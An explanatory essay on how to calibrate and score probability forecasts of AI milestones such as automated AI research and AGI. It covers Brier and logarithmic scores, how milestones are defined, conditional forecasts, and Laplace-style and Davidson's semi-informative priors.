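# Calibrating forecasts of AI milestones without a track record

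## What calibration means and why AI milestones are hard to calibrate

A forecast of an AI milestone is a probability that AI will reach some level of ability by some date, such as the probability that AI systems will carry out AI research without human help before 2029. Anyone who plans research or regulation around AI relies on such a probability, whether or not they write it down. People usually judge a forecaster by how their earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out. No such record exists for these milestones, because they have never happened and have few close parallels in history.

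Published forecasts of automated AI research differ a good deal. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at a bit below 30%, up from about 15% not long before, and warns that such guesses shift on further thought. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, which implies roughly a 20% chance by 2039. That milestone is broader than automated AI research, since the AI must outperform strong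 professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, but someone with that outlook could easily give automated AI research a 5% chance by the end of 2028.

Suppose one forecaster gives an AI milestone a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date, and another gives it 5%. If the milestone arrives in time, the 60% forecast will look better, but the 5% forecast could still have been right, because one-in-twenty events do happen. Before asking whom to believe, it helps to know what it would mean for either forecast to be right.

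### Calibration and resolution

Forecasters are calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance happen. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single forecast of 60% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

Calibration by itself is easy to achieve. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the record of long-range forecasts, gives the starker example of a person who assigns 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin and will look impressively calibrated. Both forecasters lack resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

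A reliability diagram shows calibration and resolution together. It groups forecasts into bands (0 to 20%, 20 to 40% and so on) and plots the average forecast in each band on the horizontal axis against how often the event happened on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that events in that band happened less often than the forecaster said. If the points form a flat line, the forecaster has no resolution. The forecaster who always says 30% gets a single point, on the diagonal. Wilson, in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, also lists sharpness as a property to look for in these diagrams, meaning how far the forecasts move from the base rate towards 0 and 100%.

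The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the figures for such a diagram at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 forecasts of rain as follows:

| Forecast probability of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

The frequency of rain rises from band to band, so the forecasts did separate wet periods from dry ones. Yet when the forecast was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. This is easy to do, since future forecasts of "90%" can be read as "50%". Arithmetic can fix poor calibration if the forecasts have resolution and there is a record to work from. It can't help a forecaster who says 30% every day, because those forecasts have no resolution.

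### Scoring a probability

The Brier score puts calibration and resolution into a single number. It is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of events. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

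In Brier's worked example there are ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Saying 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21, and the real forecasts scored 0.095. (Brier also counted the error on "no rain", which doubles every figure; these are on the modern scale.) The gap between 0.21 and 0.095 is what the forecaster knew about particular occasions, over and above how often it rains. More generally, for forecasts that take a limited set of values, the score splits exactly into parts:

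Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the observed frequency of the events given that probability. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate, b. For the constant forecast of 0.3, both are zero, which leaves b(1 − b) = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper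 scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different scoring rules may rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. For example, if one of a hundred unlikely events happens, a forecaster who gave each event 0% has a Brier score of 0.010 and beats a rival who gave each 10% and scores 0.018 (lower is better). On the logarithmic score, the rival wins with 0.13 because the first forecaster's score is infinite. The logarithmic ranking seems more sensible for rare events with large consequences, which is how many people think of AI milestones.

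Both scores are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. Brier wanted this property because weather forecasters had been tempted to play the scoring system instead of saying what they expected. To see how the Brier score removes the temptation, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The score the forecaster should expect is

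q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest when the squared term is zero, which happens when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.25 from reporting 0.5, and 0.30 from reporting 1.

Scoring forecasts by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome rewards exaggeration, even though it looks as reasonable as using the squared difference. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability expects a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 0.7, but only 0.30 for forecasting 1.

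### What a probability for a single event means

Whether a scoring rule is proper depends on the score a forecaster expects, but the milestone will produce only one actual score. This raises the question of what "60%" means for an event that happens at most once.

On one reading, a forecast of 60% reports a degree of belief. The forecaster would take either side of a bet at 60 cents on the dollar, or would answer 0.6 under a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel note that scoring rules became a foundation for this subjective theory of probability in the 1970s. Two people can then hold different probabilities without either having made a mistake. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate between two researchers about the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. The explosion would have to yield AI more competent than any human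 expert before 2029. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that either number called for a serious plan. Gaps between informed people are normal in this field. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty the other half.

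The alternative is to treat the forecast as a member of a set. Clark's 60% is grouped with everything else Clark has put at 60%, and the claim is that about six in ten of those forecasts come true. Other people can check that, but the result depends heavily on which forecasts somebody chooses to include. A forecaster might be well calibrated on next quarter's benchmark scores and badly calibrated on the automation of research, and nobody could tell from a record made up of benchmark questions. The two readings are compatible, because the forecaster reports a belief and other people use the set to decide how far to trust it.

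A single outcome still gives some evidence about which forecaster to trust. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2028, the 60% forecaster will have given it twelve times the probability that the 5% forecaster did, so a reader who had trusted both equally should then favour the 60% forecaster by twelve to one. If it does not arrive, the reader should favour the 5% forecaster by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 to one. One question cannot show whether the 60% forecaster says 60% to everything.

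### Why the usual check fails for AI milestones

Weather forecasters meet the requirements of the usual check. Brier's colleagues forecast rain for six-hour periods, so a forecaster could collect nearly 1,500 outcomes in a year. These are not independent tests, because neighbouring periods share the same weather, but a year contains many separate storms and dry spells, and the physics of the atmosphere stays the same. Feedback also came quickly. Within months, Brier reports, some of the complaints about the score came from disillusionment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with confidence. The practice lasted, and according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988), the National Weather Service used a slightly modified version of the score for its rain probabilities.

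An AI milestone such as the automation of AI research happens at most once, so a reliability diagram for it would have a single point, at either 0% or 100%. Adding a handful of other milestones would help little, because even ten independent events would reveal only severe miscalibration. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a similar problem.

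The outcome may also be years away. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and people who rely on that forecast have to make decisions before they can find out how good it was. Past forecasters also left little long-range record to draw on. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts seldom came with numerical probabilities; people wrote "possibly" or "likely" instead. The best-run studies, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, mostly cover shorter spans. Most questions in his Good Judgment Project ran for one to six months. An earlier Tetlock study asked experts about periods of up to 25 years, but when the results appeared in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Long waits also weaken the scoring rule, because a proper score encourages honesty only in forecasters who expect somebody to compute it. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, the organisers of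 even the most prominent long-range studies never went back to check the forecasts. Forecasters also revise their estimates, as the jump from 15% to nearly 30% at Redwood Research shows, so anyone keeping a record has to decide which version counts.

Even a long track record would help only if the future worked like the past, and in AI the causes of progress are changing. Until recently, human researchers did the work, using growing amounts of computing power. AI now does part of it. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most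 aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They could not say with confidence where the model had gone wrong.

Clark's argument has the same difficulty. It relies on trends such as the success rate on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, which rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. These trends mostly measure engineering. Clark concedes that it is unclear how much AI can automate research as well as engineering, but bets that radical new ideas may not be necessary. Even a forecaster who had predicted the engineering trends well would have no track record on whether AI progress needs such ideas.

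Finally, forecasts about AI tend to be wrong together. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) and members of the public how long a software task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The three medians were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, and a model reached 3 hours 6 minutes in early May, before the survey had closed. The groups had very different expertise but gave similar forecasts, and progress was faster than all three expected. METR's November report also moved forecasters in the same direction. In the AI Futures Project's update, every author now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown; Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. In *Quickly,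 There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi describes several others shifting the same way and complains that many of them should have updated months earlier. Even forecasters who disagree may be relying on the same evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) criticizes the trend in task length partly because people who extend the same measurements under different assumptions can reach vastly different dates. If those measurements are misleading, all the forecasts based on them will be affected.

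Shared error makes calibration especially hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of twenty AI milestones, all of which will happen if AI research speeds up sharply and none of which will happen otherwise. Even if 20% is exactly the right probability, the diagram will show a frequency of either 0% or 100%, so the twenty questions provide only as much evidence about the forecaster's calibration as one question would.

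## Defining the milestone so that its arrival can be judged

Forecasters predicted in 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Nobody can say whether they were right. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out that a machine that did well only on IQ tests might count, and so might one that played chess better than people. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If the internet is such a store, the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

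No one can mark the forecast "human-level AI by 2030" right or wrong until people agree on how good the AI must be, how to measure that, by what date it must arrive, who decides, and what to do if the measure no longer exists by then.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the AI must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The deadline is 2100. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the institute's own panel of forecasters agree that it has, so nobody has to test an AI on all those tasks. However, a footnote to the published results gives a different threshold, describing AGI as beating top human performance on the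 vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

A panel can judge things that no benchmark measures, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgment. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, and expects the panel to take five years to accept it, should answer 2050. Panel questions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report about one such question. Forecasters had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose a scenario, and the report presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario. If every forecaster were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, the probability of a majority choosing it would be zero.

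Measures become unusable more often than people expect. Researchers working for Open Philanthropy tried to check a seemingly precise 1967 forecast that the US would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. They found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. AI benchmarks can become useless within a year or two. In autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt warned in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that METR's collection of software tasks might not contain enough hard ones to be meaningful by the end of 2026. A panel of judges can also disband before a question closes. The Forecasting Research Institute set up its panel for three years, but the AGI question runs to 2100. A question that depends on a benchmark or a panel should therefore name a replacement or specify who will choose one.

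### AC, SAR and TED-AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses three milestones that are closer to the automation of AI research than AGI is.

| Milestone | It has arrived when |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | a company would choose the AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
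| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

No company is likely to face the choice that defines AC, so outsiders will have to infer what a company would choose. The figure they hear most often, the share of code that AI writes, is a poor guide to AC because a company can get nearly all its code from AI and still depend on engineers to decide what to build and check the result. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that this share rose at Anthropic from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. When Redwood Research looked into this in 2025, AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's committed code, but employees said it made them only 20–40% faster.

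Another approach is to pick a benchmark result that would correspond to AC. The natural candidate is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. But forecasters have to guess what time horizon AC requires. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. This was one reason his median date for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A forecaster could make the question much easier to resolve by writing "a one-year time horizon at 80% success" into it. The question would then be about time horizons, and the forecaster would still have to estimate how likely AC is once AI reaches that threshold.

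SAR is harder to observe because the evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This measure is closer to SAR than a share of code is, but Anthropic chooses what to count and does the counting. For METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, four researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, and that outside evaluators get access only when company policy allows it. The comparison in the definition is also hard to apply, since few leading researchers still work without AI. Anyone writing a question about SAR should name an evaluator with access to the company and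 say what happens if the company withdraws that access.

TED-AI should be more visible, at least if its developer releases it, because its effects would appear in every field. But "top" and "virtually all" are vague. The Forecasting Research Institute's thresholds of the 90th percentile and 90% of tasks are arbitrary, but two people can apply them and get the same answer. With looser wording, experts disagree even about whether a milestone has already been reached. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that it already exists.

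### A worked case: "powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and tried to state the prediction precisely enough that the outcome would show which side was wrong.

Greenblatt replaced the comparison to Nobel laureates with a list of work that such an AI could take over. It could do AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as human researchers would. It could also do nearly all the remote research work of any given company in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. This definition puts powerful AI somewhat above SAR. If AI clearly can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, the prediction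 has failed. That deadline is generous, since Greenblatt reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year. The rule is less helpful if AI can automate AI research by then but not most office work.

Employees of AI companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether AI has automated their own research. People outside a company may find out later if it doesn't release its best model. Whether AI has automated office work would take longer to judge, because the AI needs to learn the background to each job.

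The prediction also needed a probability. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its blog post, but in the document it submitted it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay that it could take much longer. Greenblatt settled on 50% for Anthropic and gave 6% as a personal estimate. On those numbers, if the prediction has not come true by July 2027, the result would favour Greenblatt by only 0.94/0.50, or 1.9 to one. If it has come true, the result would favour Anthropic by more than eight to one.

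Greenblatt worked backwards from March 2027 to earlier checkpoints. For powerful AI to arrive by then, AI would need to make research engineers 1.8 times as productive by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and 5 times by September, and to automate their work fully by December. Greenblatt's own forecast for the end of 2026 was 1.75 times, so the two views differ sharply by the middle of 2026, months before the deadline. But Anthropic never agreed to these checkpoints. Redwood Research derived them by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) to about 60% of its length, so Anthropic could miss one and fairly reply that it had expected a different route.

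### How wording moves the answer

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about two milestones that sound almost the same. It defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation of labour should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

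In the newest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap of 56 years is smaller than the 69 years in the previous survey (2047 and 2116), but AI Impacts still cannot fully explain it. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, which is a reason to distrust both dates. This does not explain the gap, because the two dates come from similar groups. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers assign people to different versions of a question at random.

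Some respondents may think the question about occupations asks when employers will actually replace people. Even a careful paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment", although AI Impacts asks only whether the machines could be built. Whatever the reason for the gap, people can quote either 2042 or 2098 and claim to be reporting what AI researchers think.

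AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* deals with this by pooling the answers to both questions. In earlier data, this gave a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The paper recommends quoting two such points instead of a median year. The spread is uncomfortably wide, but some of it is real uncertainty about what the respondents meant. A forecast that gives a single date also needs to state whether it is a median or a most likely year. Many readers of *AI 2027* took 2027 to be the year by which Kokotajlo and colleagues thought AGI more likely than not. The team later added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

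### Conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute's median dates for AGI, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, not 50%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Experts put the conditional probability at 75% by 2065, so their unconditional median is between 2050 and 2065.

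Other conditions concern what people do about AI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said that it had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown, such as government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some authors had assumed the opposite. The group decided that from then on all its forecasts would assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

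A forecast that assumes nobody slows AI down can differ a lot from one that allows for a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 60% chance by some date if nobody slows AI down, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out AC by then. The unconditional forecast is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. Two people could share these views and still publish different numbers, one giving the 60% and the other the 45%.

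A conditional forecast is also harder to check. If governments do slow AI down, the condition fails and the forecast can't be scored. The forecast also needs to define a slowdown in advance, because people could disagree about whether, say, a six-month licensing delay counts. And governments are more likely to step in when AI is advancing quickly, so the cases that can be scored will tend to be those where progress was slower. A forecaster who was right about how fast AI could advance would then seem to have overestimated it.

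### Splitting a milestone into steps

Forecasters often find it easier to judge the steps towards a milestone than the milestone itself. If it requires A, B and C, then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose milestone A is AI automating the engineering side of AI research by the end of 2028, and milestone B is AI matching the best people at choosing research directions by then. A forecaster gives A a 70% chance, and gives B a 60% chance if A happens but only 10% if it doesn't. The probability of both is 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. The overall probability of B is 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 45%, so a forecaster who treats the milestones as independent would multiply 70% by 45% and get about 32%. The error grows with the number of steps. Five steps at 80% each have a 33% chance of all happening if they are independent, but an 80% chance if the same thing would cause all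 of them. In AI research the steps are linked, because AI that can do the engineering speeds up work on the other steps.

Leaving out a necessary step makes the estimate too high. If the milestone also requires a company to give the AI enough computing power to do the research, and that has an 80% chance given the other two steps, 42% becomes 34%. Redwood Research criticises forecasts that extend the time-horizon trend to tasks lasting several months, conclude that AI will then automate engineering, and expect powerful AI soon after. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and METR compares AI with good engineers instead of the best ones. Greenblatt also thinks that one to four years could pass between automating engineering and powerful AI. A forecaster who includes a step that AI could get around will make the estimate too low.

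Assuming independence causes the opposite problem when any one of several events would be enough. A 2026 study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged that, without further safeguards, 18 of these risks were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. Treating the 18 as independent risks of 10% each gives an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If all 18 happen together or not at all, the chance is 10%. The researchers warned against combining the figures because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

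It is safest to ask for the conditional probabilities directly. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how much they would expect AI progress to accelerate given each of several hypothetical results. Greenblatt's answers to a similar question show how strongly the steps can depend on each other. If AI had made research engineers about three times as productive by June 2026 and could usually complete tasks that take several weeks, Greenblatt would have raised the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%.

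## Setting a prior for an event that has never happened

Once a milestone is defined, a forecaster needs a prior, which is the probability they assign before looking at benchmarks, company reports or other indicators. For common events such as rain, the prior comes from past frequencies. AGI has never arrived, and a past frequency of zero would suggest that it never will.

### Laplace's rule of succession

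The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on the opposite problem, predicting an event that has happened every time so far. Someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day should not be certain that it will rise tomorrow, especially after only three days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, p, and initially considered every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely.

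For an AI milestone, a trial can be a year of research, and every year so far has failed. For any given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same formula, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance of one more failure after n of them, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). So

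chance of success in the next trial = 1/(n + 2)

The same steps give (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) for the chance of m more failures, so

chance of success within the next m trials = m/(n + m + 1)

People usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, 70 years ago. With n = 70, AGI has a 1/72 (1.4%) chance of arriving next year and a 10/81 (12%) chance within ten years. But a forecaster could count from 2012 instead, when an image-recognition network called AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Then n is 14, and the chances rise to 6% for next year and 40% within ten years.

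The start date matters this much because only the number of failures lowers the probability under Laplace's rule. The chance of success reaches 50% when m equals n + 1, so the rule always gives an even chance that the event will happen within about as much time as has already passed. The median arrival date is 2097 if we count from 1956 and 2041 if we count from 2012.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson suggests choosing a start date such that failures before it tell us very little about the chance of success after it. Someone who thinks AI research had no chance of success before deep learning will therefore choose 2012. But people choose 2012 knowing how well deep learning turned out. A forecaster who restarts the count at every breakthrough will always have a short run of failures, and so a high probability of success.

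The prior can also be too low. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting each of those nearly 7,000 years as a failed trial would make AGI look hopeless. Davidson argues that a year in the ancient world should count as a small fraction of a trial because technology advanced so slowly then. If each year counts in proportion to technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to 139 modern years.

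### Choosing a first-trial probability

A worse problem with Laplace's rule is that its early probabilities are too high. Before any failures, 1/(n + 2) is one half, so someone applying the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The length of a trial also changes the answer, although it shouldn't. Davidson calculates that the chance of success in the first ten years is 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials.

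Davidson keeps Laplace's method but drops the assumption that all values of p are equally likely. In its place is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that can put most of the probability on small values of p. Two numbers determine the curve. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of "virtual successes", v, controls how quickly failures bring that chance down: after n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). If the chance starts at 1/100, fifty failures reduce it to 1/150 when v is 1 and to 1/600 when v is 0.1. Davidson finds 1/600 much too low, since fifty failures are no great surprise when each year has a 1% chance, and mostly sets v to 1. In that case

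chance of success within the next m trials = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. For AGI, the formula gives the following chances from the end of 2026:

| First-trial probability | Counting from | Next year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2012 | 6.3% | 40% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 2012 | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 1/100 | 1956 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
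| 1/300 | 2012 | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| 1/300 | 1956 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1956 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the start date hardly matters, because someone who expected AGI to be that hard learns little from 70 years of failure. The forecast then depends mainly on the first-trial probability.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's method, objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and that it makes no sense to give it a probability. But when v is 1, a first-trial probability of 1/N means that success is as likely as not within N − 1 years. A forecaster can instead ask how long someone in 1956 should have thought the whole effort was likely to take, which is a meaningful question, though not an easy one.

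### Reference classes

Davidson estimated the first-trial probability of AGI, meaning the chance of success in the first year of effort, from reference classes, which are sets of past cases that seem comparable. Davidson considers the most relevant class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so Davidson's conservative reading is a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/300. A more optimistic reading, 50% within 50 years, gives about 1/50.

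Mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts found that mathematicians had about a 1 in 170 chance of resolving each notable open conjecture in a given year. But Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI, and the rate describes mathematicians working without AI.

AGI might also belong with the technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes that there have been two such transformations (the agricultural and industrial revolutions are the usual candidates) and that each year's chance of another is proportional to technological progress. This gives a chance of about 1/130 a year, which is an upper limit for AGI because AGI is only one of the transformations that could happen.

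Davidson used these classes to arrive at a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the best single guess, but called all of the arguments fairly weak. Reviewers of the report suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. The ancient ambitions would push the probability far down. AGI resembles all of these in some way, and no calculation can show which resemblance matters, so a forecaster can often find a class that supports the answer they already had.

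One safeguard is to apply the same reasoning to other technologies. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies at once, a high first-trial probability for each would predict more transformations per decade than anyone expects. Davidson uses this argument to cap the first-trial probability at about 1/100, although choosing which ten technologies to count still requires judgment.

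Reference classes are also too coarse for carefully worded milestones. Davidson concedes that a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI might not change the judgments. A forecaster could easily end up with the same prior for Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher, even though one should arrive before the other.

### Davidson's estimates for 2036

Counting calendar years doesn't account for how much work people do each year. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers to date, or as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Davidson used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI will take.

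The number of AI papers was growing by about 11% a year, while US research effort as a whole had grown by 4.3%. If the growth in papers reflects the growth in researchers, a year of AI research counts as about two and a half typical years. The 64 years up to 2020 become about 160 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%, compared with 4% if each year counts as one trial. Using computing power to count trials gave 15%, partly because half the weight went to a much later start date.

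Davidson gave each of the three ways of counting a weight of 30%, and the possibility that AGI is impossible the remaining 10%. Methods that had made AGI likely before 2020 then lost some weight because it hadn't arrived. The final estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, though plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%.

Computing power has since grown much faster than the lower of Davidson's two projections. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that it grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. At that rate, it increases 2,000-fold in six years, rather than the sixteen years in that projection. Forecasts have also moved a long way. Zvi now puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

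In 2020, Davidson's calendar-year calculation gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. It now gives 2.6%, because the only new information it uses is that AGI still hasn't arrived. In the discussion under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson calculated that the overall estimate of 8% would fall to about 4% if there was no AGI by the end of 2028. Someone who updated only in this way would have come to think AGI by 2036 steadily less likely during six years of rapid progress.

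This doesn't show that 8% was a mistake in 2021. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to human abilities and how fast it was improving, and said that some people would consider this the most important evidence. At the time, Davidson expected the omission to make the near-term probabilities too high, since the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI, but today it makes them too low.

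### Biological anchors

A structural prior comes from a model of what drives the outcome. Election forecasters build one from the state of the economy, and the AI Futures Project has a model for AI. The best-known structural prior for AI comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, written at Open Philanthropy. It concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

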